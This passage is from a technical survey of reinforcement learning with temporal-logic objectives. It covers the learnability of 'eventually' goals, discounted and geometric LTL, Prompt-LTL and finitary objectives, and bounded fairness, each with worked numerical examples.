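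- The failure probabilities of all the stages add up to a finite number. By a standard result, the Borel–Cantelli lemma, only finitely many stages then fail, with probability 1.

For the stuck door with p = 0.001, the gap is 1/2 and the guess is low enough from stage 10 on. The failure probabilities for those stages add up to less than 0.2%, so the learner has a better than 99.8% chance of choosing to push in all of them.

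This doesn't contradict the impossibility results, because the learner can never determine that it has reached such a stage. If the door has not opened by stage 50, p may still be smaller than every guess so far.

Palasamudram and colleagues also calculate how small the gap can be. If D is a common denominator for each action's transition probabilities, the gap is at least

(2D)^(−2|A||S|) × 2^(−2|S|),

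where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. If we count the door problem as three states (shut, open and jammed) and two actions, with D = 1,000, this formula guarantees a small enough error only from stage 138. The actual gap of 1/2 is large enough from stage 2.

The proof also requires far too many samples to be practical, a number Palasamudram and colleagues call "astronomically large". Even if the proof has to follow runs for just 10 steps, the formula with δ′ = 0.01 requires about 3 × 10¹⁷ samples of each relevant transition in stage 2. In their implementation, the number of runs therefore grows only with the square of k and in proportion to the number of states found. The implementation also ends a run if no new state has appeared for a long time. The theorem doesn't cover these shortcuts.

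They tested this version on nine standard models with between 7 and 27,766 states, running each ten times. The policy's success rate usually settled in stage 2, and at the latest in stage 7, for a Pac-Man model. Learning took from 55 to 569 million samples. In the largest model, the learner had seen only 3.9% of the states when it found a policy that always succeeds. The learned policies came within 0.01 of the best possible success probability in all nine models. However, in six of the models that probability is 1, and in a seventh it is 0, so every policy there is optimal.

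The bounds took much longer to settle than the policies. In a model of philosophers sharing forks, the policy settled in stage 2, but the bounds began to converge only around stage 16. Palasamudram and colleagues suggest that this happens because the gap between policies is usually much larger than the worst case. The stuck door shows another possible reason. As soon as the learner has seen a push succeed, pushing has an upper bound of 1 and ramming has one of only about 1/2, so the learner chooses to push, which is the right policy. But the lower bound for pushing can't rise above the one for ramming until the margin c is smaller than the observed frequency of success. With p = 0.001 and δ′ = 0.01, this takes about 2.6 million pushes.

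### The long-run average ignores any finite delay

A long-run average gives no extra weight to early steps, so it avoids the problem that discounting has with very late success. For "eventually X", Alur and colleagues use a small machine that remembers whether X has happened, and pays 1 at every step from then on and 0 before. The policy's average reward then equals its probability of reaching X. In the two-state system, the averages are as follows:

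| Plan | First 1,000 steps | First million steps | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go at step 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Go at step 501 | 0.5 | 0.9995 | 1 |
| Go at step 500,001 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Never go | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The share of steps without reward shrinks to zero after any finite delay, so only "never" has a lower long-run average.

The machine's memory is essential. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) describes a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. Suppose the car's reward at each step depends only on its current move. After its one visit, whenever that happens, the car drives elsewhere forever, just like a car that never visits. Both cars therefore have the same average reward, so no choice of rewards can make the average favour the car that completes its task.

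Alur and colleagues proved that no machine that observes only whether X holds, even if it remembers its past observations, can translate the goal "infinitely often X" into an average reward for every environment. If X occurs rarely enough, the average is close to that of a history in which X never occurs. An agent could then prefer a policy that makes X frequent but has a small risk of total failure over one under which X is rare but certain to keep occurring.

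Le and colleagues solve this with a machine that also observes the environment's states. If the possible transitions are known, the machine assigns one action to each state where the agent can begin satisfying the goal forever. These actions keep the agent in a loop that satisfies the goal. The machine gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent follows them, and nothing after the agent first deviates.

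To see why the assigned actions are necessary, suppose an agent can stay in one state or alternate between it and another, and has to visit the other state infinitely often. Both states belong to an accepting end component, so if the machine rewarded the agent for being in this component, the agent could get the maximum reward without ever visiting the other state. The machine instead requires it to alternate. Visits at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on would satisfy the original goal but not this requirement. Under the translation, every policy with the highest average reward is optimal for the goal, but some policies that are optimal for the goal get a lower average reward. The translation doesn't penalise delays before the agent reaches a state with an assigned action.

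If the possible transitions are unknown, the machine records those seen so far and revises the assigned actions when a new one appears. This works for every omega-regular goal, and policies that are close to optimal for the reward are equally close to optimal for the goal. However, the machine grows exponentially.

To learn from the average reward, Le and colleagues solve a series of discounted problems. In round k, the discount factor is 1 − 1/k and the permitted error is 1/k. Some policy is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1, and such a policy also has the highest average reward. By the earlier formula, an exact solution of round k for the stuck door favours pushing if p is above 1/(k + 1). With p = 0.001, it favours pushing from round 1,000 on. The rising discount factor therefore has a similar role to the falling guess in the staged algorithm.

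Le and colleagues' theorem states that, with probability 1, all policies from some round on have the highest average reward. Palasamudram and colleagues call this result weaker than theirs, but they read it as showing only that the policies' values converge to the best value. The staged algorithm's clearer advantages are that its proof relates the number of stages to properties of the environment, and that its designers have tested an implementation.

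### Measuring the loss during learning

Neither of these guarantees tells a user how good the current policy is. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, provide this information by bounding the *regret*. This is the total shortfall in satisfaction probability over all training episodes so far:

R(K) = (v\* − v₁) + (v\* − v₂) + … + (v\* − v_K),

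where v\* is the best satisfaction probability and v_k is that of the policy used in episode k. A learner is "regret-free" if its average regret, R(K)/K, tends to 0. The regret of Majumdar and colleagues' algorithm grows roughly in proportion to √K, so its average regret falls in proportion to 1/√K. If the average is 0.1 after 10,000 episodes, for example, it should be about 0.01 after a million.

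The algorithm requires a known lower limit on the nonzero transition probabilities. It uses this limit to learn which transitions are possible, and that information is enough to make the choice at the stuck door. Any LTL goal then reduces to reaching some states while avoiding others. In each episode, the algorithm calculates a range for every transition probability and follows the policy that would be best under the most favourable values in those ranges.

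Even a good policy may take a very long time to reach the goal, so a training episode might never end. Majumdar and colleagues therefore give each episode a deadline, after which the agent returns to the start. They set the deadlines so that the number of episodes that exceed them and the regret from the other episodes both grow more slowly than K. The deadlines apply only to training. Regret still depends on each policy's chance of ever satisfying the goal, so a policy is not penalized for succeeding late.

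A user can stop training when the bound on the average regret is low enough. But as Palasamudram and colleagues point out, a regret-free learner may keep producing bad policies forever. Suppose some policy always succeeds. In episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, a learner uses a policy that always fails, and in all the others it uses an optimal one. After a million episodes, its regret is 1,000 and its average regret is 0.001, yet the policy from the millionth episode always fails. A user who instead picks one of the million policies at random has a 99.9% chance of getting an optimal one.

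## Temporal logic in which later counts for less

Learning is hard without a deadline because "eventually" gives full credit for success after a billion steps and none for never succeeding. A designer can change the goal so that later success is worth less, instead of giving the learner more information. The discount is then part of the goal, whereas the earlier methods used it only to compute a satisfaction probability.

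*Discounting in LTL* (Almagor, Boker and Kupferman, 2014) developed this idea for checking hardware and software. In ordinary LTL, "every request is eventually answered" is true both of a system that answers at once and of one that takes a year. Almagor and colleagues replace "true" and "false" with a number between 0 and 1, which falls as the wait gets longer.

### The value of a formula

Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, apply a version of this logic to MDPs. A basic statement has value 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. "Not φ" has value 1 minus the value of φ, "φ or ψ" has the larger of the two values, and "φ and ψ" has the smaller. Every temporal operator has a discount factor λ below 1. Counting positions in the history from 0:

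- **F p** has value λⁿ if p first holds at position n, and 0 if p never holds.
- **G p** has value 1 − λⁿ if p first fails at position n, and 1 if p never fails.
- **φ U ψ** has value maxᵢ min(λⁱψᵢ, λ⁰φ₀, …, λⁱ⁻¹φᵢ₋₁), where φⱼ and ψⱼ are the values of φ and ψ from position j on. (If no maximum exists, the value is the supremum.)

When p and q are basic statements, "p until q" has value λⁿ if q first holds at position n and p holds at every earlier position. If p fails before q holds, or q never holds, the value is 0.

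In the two-state system, let position 0 be the first state that the agent chooses. With λ = 0.9, the values are:

| Plan | Eventually in state 1 | Always in state 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Go now | 1 | 0 |
| Go after 10 steps | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Never go | 0 | 1 |

The values for "eventually" are the same as with a discounted reward for reaching state 1, so the agent goes there immediately. But the discount also weakens "always". An agent that leaves state 0 after 44 steps gets a value of 0.99, almost as much as one that never leaves.

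Almagor and colleagues allow any discount that keeps falling and tends to 0, such as 1/(i + 1) after i steps. Their logic keeps the ordinary operators alongside the discounted ones. A system passes if its value is at least a chosen threshold. With λ = 0.9 and a threshold of 0.5, "eventually p" passes only if p holds within 6 steps, so the checker has finitely many cases to examine. For discounts of the form λⁱ, this check is in the same complexity class as for ordinary LTL. If the logic also has an operator for averaging two values, some questions become undecidable.

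### Operators that expire

Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) introduced geometric LTL in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*. Each operator has a time window that closes with a fixed probability at every step. "Eventually p" requires p to hold at some point before the window closes, and "always p" requires p to hold at every step until then. For a single "eventually", the window works like the random clock that is equivalent to discounting. If the window closes with probability 0.1 per step, an agent that goes to state 1 after 10 steps again gets 0.35.

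Littman and colleagues wanted goals that keep their meaning from one environment to another, which they argue is hard to achieve with rewards. Suppose a robot has to reach a goal without touching a wall. Route 1 touches a wall once and then reaches the goal. Route 2 leaves the robot stuck against a wall forever with probability p, and otherwise reaches the goal safely. Only route 2 can succeed. But with a discount factor of 0.8, a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty r for each step at a wall, the robot prefers route 2 only if

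r(0.8 − 4p) > 0.64p.

Any penalty above 0.16 works if p is 0.1, but no penalty works if p is 0.3, because a stuck robot is penalized at every step. Under the formula "no wall until the goal", only the first contact matters, because it already makes the formula false. The robot therefore chooses route 2 whenever p is below 1.

The two logics give different values when a formula combines operators. "Always stay in state 0, and eventually leave it" is a contradiction in ordinary LTL. In discounted LTL, an agent that leaves after k steps gets the smaller of 1 − 0.9ᵏ and 0.9ᵏ. This value peaks at 0.48 when k = 7, so the agent has a reason to wait. In geometric LTL, the two operators' windows close independently, so the agent succeeds with probability (1 − 0.9ᵏ) × 0.9ᵏ, which is never above 0.25. Alur and colleagues object that the meaning of geometric LTL is unclear when one operator is inside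 another.

### Early starts, long runs and short gaps

Nested operators in discounted LTL can have different discount factors. Take "eventually always p", with factor λ₁ for "eventually" and λ₂ for "always". If p holds for m steps in a row starting at position n, that run has value

λ₁ⁿ(1 − λ₂ᵐ),

and the history gets the value of its best run. The first factor rewards an early start and the second a long run.

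Suppose a robot's goal is to eventually stay in room B forever. One robot is there from the start but leaves after 10 steps. Another arrives after 5 steps and never leaves. Without discounting, only the second satisfies the goal. With both discount factors at 0.9, however, the first gets a value of 0.65 and the second 0.59. Raising λ₂ to 0.99 reduces the first robot's value to 0.10 and leaves the second's at 0.59.

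For "always eventually p", a gap of m steps without p, starting at position n, incurs a penalty of λ₁ⁿ(1 − λ₂ᵐ). The value of the history is 1 minus the largest penalty of any gap. λ₂ determines how much the length of a gap matters, and λ₁ determines how much less a late gap is penalized than an early one. The table compares this formula, with both factors set to 0.9, to one from Almagor and colleagues' logic that discounts only "eventually".

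| When p holds | Both operators discounted | Only "eventually" discounted | Infinitely often? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every second step | 0.91 | 0.90 | yes |
| Every tenth step | 0.45 | 0.39 | yes |
| Steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, … | 0.78 | 0 | yes |
| Each of the first 50 steps, then never | 0.995 | 0 | no |

When "always" and "eventually" are both discounted, the agent that gives up after 50 steps gets the highest value, although it is the only one that fails the ordinary goal. With an ordinary "always", late gaps matter as much as early ones, so the value is above 0 only if all the gaps stay within some finite limit. Alur and colleagues nevertheless require a discount on every operator, because their learning guarantee depends on it.

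### Which policies are best, and what they must remember

In a finite MDP, a fully discounted formula always has a best policy. The second of Dubins and Savage's conditions holds automatically, as it does with discounted rewards, so an agent with correct values for every history can safely follow the greedy rule.

However, the best policy may have to count steps. In the example of staying in state 0 and eventually leaving, the agent should leave after 7 steps with λ = 0.9, 69 steps with λ = 0.99 and 693 steps with λ = 0.999. Alur and colleagues prove that finite memory is always enough if all operators have the same discount factor, but the best policy may need infinite memory if the factors differ.

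Their counterexample for different factors works as follows. A robot waits in a hall until a door opens at random. It then enters room 1 and decides when to move on to room 2, where it stays. Its goal combines "eventually always in room 1", with factors λ₁ and λ₂, and "eventually in room 2", with factor λ₂. If it spends k₀ steps in the hall and k₁ in room 1, its value is

min(λ₁^k₀ (1 − λ₂^k₁), λ₂^(k₀+k₁)).

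With λ₁ = 0.8 and λ₂ = 0.9, the robot should stay in room 1 for 7 steps after 1 step in the hall, for 13 steps after 10, and for 23 steps after 20. A longer wait in the hall reduces the first term more than the second, so the robot has to stay longer in room 1 to balance them. The wait in the hall has no upper limit, so no finite memory can store it.

With a single discount factor, Alur and colleagues can turn the formula into an ordinary discounted reward. They build a reward machine, this time without a recurring duty, whose discounted rewards add up to the formula's value on every history:

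- For "eventually p", the machine pays 0 until p holds and 1 − λ at every step from then on. If p first holds at position n, the discounted total is λⁿ.
- For "not φ", it replaces each payment c with 1 − λ − c.
- For "φ or ψ", it has to pay the larger of two totals. It tracks their difference after n steps, divided by λⁿ. Once this reaches 1, the smaller total can never catch up and the machine can ignore it.
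- For "eventually φ", it starts a new copy of the machine for φ at each step, and drops any copy that can no longer have the largest total.

With a shared factor, the scaled differences take only finitely many values, so the machine is finite. An agent can then use any standard method for discounted rewards on the product of the machine and the MDP. Alur and colleagues summarise how the kinds of goal compare:

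| Goal | Memory for a best policy | Computing a best policy in a known MDP | PAC guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LTL | finite | possible | impossible in general |
| Discounted LTL, different factors | may be infinite | open | possible |
| Discounted LTL, one factor | finite | possible | possible |

### Why discounted goals are learnable

Suppose a robot must stay in a safe room forever, and one of its actions carries a risk e of leaving at each step. Ordinary "always" gives that action a value of 1 if e is 0, and 0 if e is one in a billion. Discounted "always" with λ = 0.9 gives it a value of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9e), which is 1 for e = 0 and 0.991 for e = 0.001. A learner that can't tell these two cases apart therefore loses less than 0.01 by choosing wrongly.

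Alur and colleagues prove the general case. If two histories agree for at least log ε/log λ steps, where λ is the largest factor in the formula, their values differ by at most ε. With λ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, 44 steps are enough, so the learner can treat the goal as a 44-step task and use an existing algorithm with a PAC guarantee. But their definition of PAC learning doesn't require the number of samples to be polynomial. The learner tracks the whole history of labels, and even with a single basic statement there can be up to 2⁴⁴ (about 18 trillion) histories of that length.

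Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, had proved a similar result for every continuous objective, meaning one that gives nearly equal values to histories that agree for long enough. Their result covers geometric LTL too. As with continuous utility functions in the button problem, the drawback is that very late success is worth almost nothing.

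### Giving up certainty for speed

The main objection to discounted LTL is that an agent may give up certain success for a faster gamble. Suppose it can either act now, with a 95% chance of success and a 5% chance of permanent failure, or wait 10 steps for certain success. It prefers the gamble if 0.95 > λ¹⁰, which holds when the discount factor λ is below about 0.9949.

| λ | Value of certain success in 10 steps | Choice | Longest wait for certainty that beats 95% now |
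|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | gamble | none |
| 0.99 | 0.904 | gamble | 5 steps |
| 0.995 | 0.951 | wait | 10 steps |
| 0.999 | 0.990 | wait | 51 steps |

Raising λ only makes the same difficulty appear at longer waits. In *GUBS*, Freire and Delgado (2017) prove a corresponding result for discounted costs. For any fixed discount factor, there is a problem in which the policy with the lower chance of success ranks higher.

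*Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (2012) points out that discounting costs can even make an agent prefer never to succeed. If each step of waiting has a cost of 1 and λ is 0.9, waiting forever has a total discounted cost of 10, so an agent that would incur a cost of 12 to reach the goal never goes. Discounted "eventually" doesn't have this fault, because never succeeding always has value 0.

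The reply to the main objection is that designers often want to trade some certainty for speed. Jackermeier and Abate discount every step for this reason, and note a connection between their objective and discounted LTL. Freire and Delgado give the example of a person who wants to cross a river above a waterfall. The person can walk 10,000 metres to a bridge or swim, and swimming is safer the farther they first walk from the waterfall. A planner that maximises the chance of success, and uses cost only to break ties, always chooses the bridge. Freire and Delgado prove that such a planner may accept an arbitrarily large cost for an arbitrarily small gain in safety.

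A discount in the formula also lets a reader see the rate of exchange. For λ close to 1, a policy's value is roughly

chance of success × (1 − (1 − λ) × average delay when it succeeds).

With λ = 0.99, the agent therefore treats one step of delay as equivalent to losing about 1% of the chance of success. A designer who would give up 5% of that chance to save 10 steps can set λ to 0.9949. But the agent would then also give up 40% to save 100 steps and more than 99% to save 1,000, which the designer may not want.

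One of Almagor and colleagues' slower discounts would help with this. For example, 190/(190 + i) is also 0.95 after 10 steps, but still 0.66 after 100. But an agent that restarts the discount whenever it re-plans may change its mind. If it can have a 96% chance of reaching its goal in 100 steps or be certain of reaching it in 110, it plans to wait for certainty. After 100 steps, it re-plans and takes the 96% chance instead.

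The formula for values near λ = 1 comes from Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that with a finite set of policies and a fixed time limit, the optimal policy for any λ close enough to 1 has the highest possible chance of success, and speed only breaks ties. How close λ must be to 1 depends on the problem. They also applied a discount to language models solving maths problems, counting each token of reasoning as one step. The models' answers became substantially shorter with no loss of accuracy.

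Other proposals limit how much chance of success an agent will give up to lower its cost. Freire and Delgado add a fixed bonus K for reaching the goal to a utility that falls with cost and ranges over an interval of length 1. A policy can then beat a safer one only if its chance of success is more than K/(K + 1) times the safer policy's. With K = 19, the agent never accepts less than 95% of the best available chance, whatever the environment. If its utility for cost is 0.9ⁿ after n steps, reaching the goal immediately is worth 20, reaching it after 10 steps is worth 19.35, and never reaching it is worth 0. The bonus restores the gap between late and never, but it also brings back the difficulty of learning from samples.

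*Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends* (Roche, Watanabe and Chanel, 2026) describes a planner that minimises the average cost of successful runs while meeting a minimum chance of success set by the operator. If the operator requires 99% in the example above, the planner can take the 95% gamble one time in five and wait for certainty the rest of the time. The exact algorithm assumes that every relevant run ends within a known budget, such as a battery's capacity or a mission deadline.

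## Requiring a bound on the wait without naming it

As we saw in the previous section, discounting only the "eventually" in a recurring goal separates schedules with bounded gaps from those without. A designer may want only this yes-or-no distinction, without having to specify how much certainty to trade for speed. They can get it by requiring that a single finite bound hold for every wait, while leaving its size open.

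In *From Liveness to Promptness* (2007), Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi created Prompt-LTL, a logic that can require a bound on the wait without naming it. They observe that designers who write "eventually" tend to mean "within some bound", but may not know what the bound should be. The right number can depend on a system that doesn't exist yet, and a large number in the formula can make its automaton very large.

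### One bound for every wait

Prompt-LTL adds the operator F_p ("promptly eventually") to LTL. For a given k, F_p X holds at step i if X holds at one of the steps i, i + 1, …, i + k. A system satisfies a formula if a single k makes the formula true on every run. This k applies to every F_p in the formula and at every step.

GF_p X therefore means that, for some k, X happens at least once in any k + 1 consecutive steps. If X happens only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, GF X holds but GF_p X does not, because the gaps keep doubling and eventually exceed any bound. A bound of 100, for example, fails at step 129, when the next X is 127 steps away. GF_p X also rules out the growing gaps that gave the letter-writing agent its best average reward.

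For any fixed k, GF_p X is a safety property, because the first wait longer than k permanently violates it. If k is left unspecified, it is a liveness property again. After any finite delay, an agent in the two-state system can still satisfy it with a large enough bound, such as two million after a million steps in state 0. The requirement rules out policies with unbounded waits, but it doesn't set a step by which the agent must move. An agent that makes a new plan at every step can therefore raise k each time and never leave state 0.

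### When a finite controller already has a bound

Suppose a robot's controller has 8 memory states, its environment has 50 states, and the controller guarantees GF X whatever the environment does. If 401 steps in a row passed without X, some combination of memory state and environment state would occur twice among them. The environment could then repeat its moves between those two occurrences forever, and X would never happen again, which contradicts the guarantee. So at most 400 steps in a row can pass without X.

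*Finitary Winning in ω-Regular Games* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Horn, 2009) states the general result that a controller can guarantee bounded gaps from exactly the states where it can guarantee GF X. Requiring a bound therefore never makes an achievable goal of this kind impossible. It only excludes controllers with infinite memory, such as one that follows the schedule 1, 2, 4, 8.

The bound can still be impractically large. A controller with a 64-bit counter could keep doubling its gaps until they reach 2⁶³ steps and then stop lengthening them. At a million steps per second, each of the longest gaps would last about 290,000 years, yet the controller would still satisfy GF_p X.

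A similar argument covers a single "eventually". If every run of a system with n states reaches X, each run does so within n steps, so F_p X and F X are equivalent for finite systems when X is a basic statement.

Both arguments assume that an endless wait would violate the goal. Kupferman and colleagues give a three-state machine for which this isn't true. The machine can stay in its first state, where q holds, for any number of steps, or forever. If it leaves, it passes through a state without q and then stays forever in a third state where q holds. Every run satisfies FG q ("from some step on, always q"), including the run that never leaves the first state. But the machine can leave arbitrarily late, and "always q" then becomes true only after the middle state, so no single bound k on the wait covers all runs.

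Each run of this machine has a bound, but no single bound holds for all runs. Checking runs one at a time therefore cannot decide whether a system satisfies F_p G q, so the formula is not a property in Alpern and Schneider's sense.

### Two colours in place of a number

Trying one k after another can't show that a system has no bound, because a search that has failed up to a million might succeed at a million and one. Kupferman and colleagues instead use what they call the alternating-colour technique, which turns the question into one about ordinary LTL:

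1. Colour every step of a run green or red, and require both colours to occur infinitely often. This divides the run into finite blocks, each of a single colour.
2. Replace every F_p X by the requirement that X occurs in the current block, in the next block, or at the first step after that. For a green step, the LTL formula is "green U (red U X)", and for a red step the colours change places.

The new formula doesn't contain k. If every wait in the original run is at most k steps, then any colouring whose blocks have at least k steps satisfies the new formula. Conversely, if a colouring satisfies it and no block is longer than k steps, then no wait is longer than 2k. For example, if X occurs at every tenth step, a colouring with blocks of ten steps satisfies the formula, so no wait exceeds 20.

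However, the new formula requires only that each block be finite. For example, if the visits occur at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the colour changes at each visit, then both colours recur forever and every wait ends at the next colour change. The formula therefore holds even though the gaps between visits grow without bound.

Finite memory rules this out for a controller. The designer adds the colour to the controller's outputs and looks for a controller that satisfies the new formula. If one exists, then one with finitely many states, say n, also exists. In a block longer than n + 1 steps, some state would repeat. The environment could then repeat the inputs between those two visits forever, and the colour would never change again, which the formula forbids. So no block is longer than n + 1 steps, and no wait is longer than 2n + 2.

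To check an existing system, one looks for a counterexample, which is a coloured run where some wait lasts longer than two blocks and every block contains a loop. A loop occurs when the system and the automaton for the formula return to the same combined state. Repeating the loops makes the blocks arbitrarily long, so the wait can exceed any k. For example, suppose the three-state machine stays in its first state for three green steps and three red ones, then leaves soon after the colour changes back to green. Both blocks contain a loop, and repeating each loop 1,000 times delays "always q" by more than 2,000 steps.

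Neither task is harder in the worst case than it is for ordinary LTL. Checking a system is PSPACE-complete and takes time linear in the size of the system and exponential in the length of the formula. Building a controller is 2EXPTIME-complete, so it can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

Even when the answer is positive, the bound may be enormous. Kupferman and colleagues describe a short formula that requires a system to count in binary and promptly reach the highest number. With a 30-bit counter, the smallest possible bound is about a billion steps.

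### An environment that takes longer each time

Chatterjee and colleagues study *finitary* objectives, which require the waits in a run to stay within some bound from some step on. The bound can differ from run to run. Each state has a number. An odd number counts as a request, and only a smaller even number counts as an answer to it. The ordinary version, a parity objective, requires that if a request recurs forever, answers to it recur forever too.

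One example from Chatterjee and colleagues works like a repair shop that takes one job at a time. Each job needs a part from a supplier, and the shop can't finish the job until the part arrives. If a part never arrives, only finitely many jobs come in, so the shop meets the ordinary objective. If every part arrives, the shop finishes every job and also meets the objective. But if the supplier takes one day for the first job, two for the second, three for the third and so on, the waits exceed every bound, and the shop can't prevent this. A supplier with finite memory couldn't keep lengthening its delays, and Chatterjee and colleagues show that an opponent of a finitary objective in general needs infinite memory.

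Requiring a bound can also give a reason to choose one controller over another. In another of their examples, a server receives two types of request, and a second request of the same type can't arrive until the server has dealt with the first. The server can handle the newest request first, like a stack, or the oldest first, like a queue. Both methods meet the ordinary objective, which is that the server deals infinitely often with every type that arrives infinitely often. With the queue, no request waits more than 6 steps, but with the stack, the environment can keep a type-1 request waiting by sending one type-2 request after another. By sending more of them each time, it can make the waits grow without bound.

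The stack has finite memory but no bound on the wait. Again, this is possible because an endless wait doesn't violate the ordinary objective. If a type-1 request waits forever, type 1 has arrived only finitely often. If the objective were instead that every request eventually gets an answer, the stack would fail it, even though that objective requires no bound.

Requiring a bound can make a problem easier to solve. Chatterjee and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for finitary parity games, when nobody knew one for ordinary parity games. The controller also needs no memory, a result that *Characterizing Positionality in Games of Infinite Duration over Infinite Graphs* (2022) extends to games with infinitely many states. *Timed Games with Bounded Window Parity Objectives* (2022) covers a version with real-valued clocks, where finding the states from which the controller can win takes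 at most exponential time.

### Chance exceeds every bound

Suppose a robot has to get through a door again and again, and each attempt independently succeeds with probability 1/2. It gets through infinitely often with probability 1. But each time it arrives at the door, its first k attempts all fail with probability 2⁻ᵏ. This probability is the same on every round and there are infinitely many rounds, so with probability 1 the robot needs more than k attempts infinitely often.

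This is true for every k. Each k therefore has probability 0 of bounding the waits from some round on, and countably many events of probability 0 together still have probability 0. So with probability 1, no k bounds the waits from any round on. *Life is Random, Time is Not* (Brihaye, Delgrange and colleagues, 2019) uses an example of this kind to show how chance affects *window objectives*, which require an answer within a window that slides along the run. In the bounded version, some window length has to work from some step on.

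For a door that the robot has to get through only once, each run has a bound, but no single bound covers all runs:

| Requirement | Probability, one passage | Probability, endless passages |
|---|---|---|
| The robot always gets through eventually | 1 | 1 |
| Some bound holds for all waits in the run | 1 | 0 |
| No wait exceeds k attempts, with k chosen in advance | 1 − 2⁻ᵏ | 0 |

Unlike with chance, if a controller can guarantee a bounded window against every opponent, one window length works for all runs, as Brihaye and colleagues recall. For parity objectives, a window length equal to the number of states is enough.

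The zeros in the table can be misleading in practice. At one attempt per second, the first run of 20 failures comes after about 24 days on average, and the first run of 100 after about six trillion times the age of the universe. A bound of 100 attempts would therefore hold for as long as anyone could use the door, but the robot still fails the requirement with probability 1.

The requirement also can't rank the two doors from the first section, which open on 90% and 0.1% of attempts. If the robot has to pass again and again, both have bounded waits with probability 0. A detour that always takes 10,000 steps has bounded waits with probability 1, so it ranks above both doors, even though the first door takes only 1.1 attempts on average.

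Brihaye and colleagues show that this all-or-nothing result holds for every end component. They replace chance with an opponent who can pick any outcome that has positive probability. If the agent can keep the waits bounded against this opponent from somewhere in the component, it can do so with probability 1 in the original MDP. Otherwise, no strategy gives an agent that stays in the component more than probability 0 of keeping them bounded. The best overall probability is therefore the highest chance of reaching a component where the agent can keep the waits bounded with probability 1. For parity objectives, an algorithm can compute this in polynomial time, and the agent needs no memory.

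*Stochastic Games with Finitary Objectives* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Horn, 2009) studies games with both chance and an opponent. They note that finitary objectives are not omega-regular. A designer therefore can't simply translate such an objective into a Büchi automaton and use the rewards from the earlier sections.

Ignoring runs of probability 0 often makes ordinary goals easier to meet. A system that tosses a coin at every step to decide whether to stay idle could stay idle forever, but only with probability 0. *Fairness and promptness in Muller formulas* (Tible, Oualhadj and Varacca, 2022) proves that ignoring such runs doesn't help with prompt recurring goals. If such a goal holds with probability 1 under a single bound, it holds on every run, because a run that breaks the bound does so after finitely many steps, and every possible finite beginning has a positive probability.

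Suppose, for example, that a robot tosses a coin at every step to decide whether to change rooms. Any infinite run visits room A infinitely often or room B infinitely often. But for any bound k, the robot may spend k + 1 steps in A and then k + 1 in B, so the wait for each room exceeds k at some point. If the goal applies only after some initial phase, ignoring runs of probability 0 does make checking easier, and Tible and colleagues give a quadratic-time algorithm.

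A designer can soften the requirement by grading it. Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann (2018), in *Robust, Expressive, and Quantitative Linear Temporal Logics*, combine Prompt-LTL with a logic that has five truth values. For a given k, the formula "always promptly X" takes the first of these values that applies:

1. Every wait for X is at most k steps.
2. Every wait is at most k steps from some point on.
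3. X happens infinitely often.
4. X happens at least once.
5. X never happens.

Visits at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on now get the third value instead of counting as a complete failure, and an agent that never acts gets the fifth. The robot that has to pass repeatedly also gets the third value with probability 1, whichever of the two doors it uses. Checking systems and building controllers remain in the same complexity classes as for ordinary LTL.

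### Schedulers with a limit on delay

In a concurrent system, a scheduler decides which process moves next. The usual fairness assumption is that every process moves infinitely often. The scheduler can still give a process turns only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. If that process answers each request on its next turn, there is no upper bound on how long requests wait, even though its own program causes no delay.

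*Promptness and Bounded Fairness in Concurrent and Parameterized Systems* (Jacobs, Sakr and Zimmermann, 2019) therefore assumes *bounded fairness*, which means that, for some b, every process moves at least once in any b + 1 consecutive steps. A system satisfies a prompt requirement under this assumption if, for every b, there is a k that bounds the wait on all runs with that b. For example, if a process answers each request within 10 of its own moves and moves at least once in any 5 consecutive steps, it answers within 50 steps.

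More generally, suppose two runs go through the same sequence of situations, and the time they spend in each one differs by at most a factor of d. Jacobs and colleagues prove that if a Prompt-LTL formula without "next" holds on one run with bound k, it holds on the other with bound d × k. Without a limit on the factor, the formula can hold on one run and fail on the other for every bound. For example, if X occurs at every second step of a run, stretching the pauses more and more produces a run that violates GF_p X for every k.

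Jacobs and colleagues use this result to check systems with any number of processes. In one example, processes share data. A process may start reading only if no other process is writing, and may start writing only if no other process is reading or writing. Earlier work had found a *cutoff* for certain classes of such protocols, meaning a number of processes for which a single check gives the answer for all larger numbers. They show that in many cases cutoffs also exist for prompt requirements, including in systems where processes pass a token to one another.

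Bounded fairness assumes away part of the problem, because a run in which other processes block a reader for more than b steps doesn't count as fair. The bound may also grow with the system. If 100 processes take turns one at a time, b has to be at least 99, and with 1,000 processes at least 999. So a check that succeeds for every number of processes shows that each system has some bound, but not that the same bound works for all of them.

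## Fixed deadlines and timers

An agent that only has to keep its waits within some unspecified bound can raise that bound every time it makes a new plan. A designer can prevent this by specifying the bound. "X within k steps" means that X holds now or at one of the next k steps. If X holds at none of them, the goal is permanently violated. A monitor can therefore return "false" at step k, which it can never do for plain "eventually X".

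The deadline therefore turns the goal into a safety property, so an agent achieves the goal if it never makes the goal impossible. Suppose the agent in the two-state system starts in state 0 and has to reach state 1 within 5 steps. It can stay at steps 1 to 4, but it has to go at step 5 because staying would make the goal impossible.

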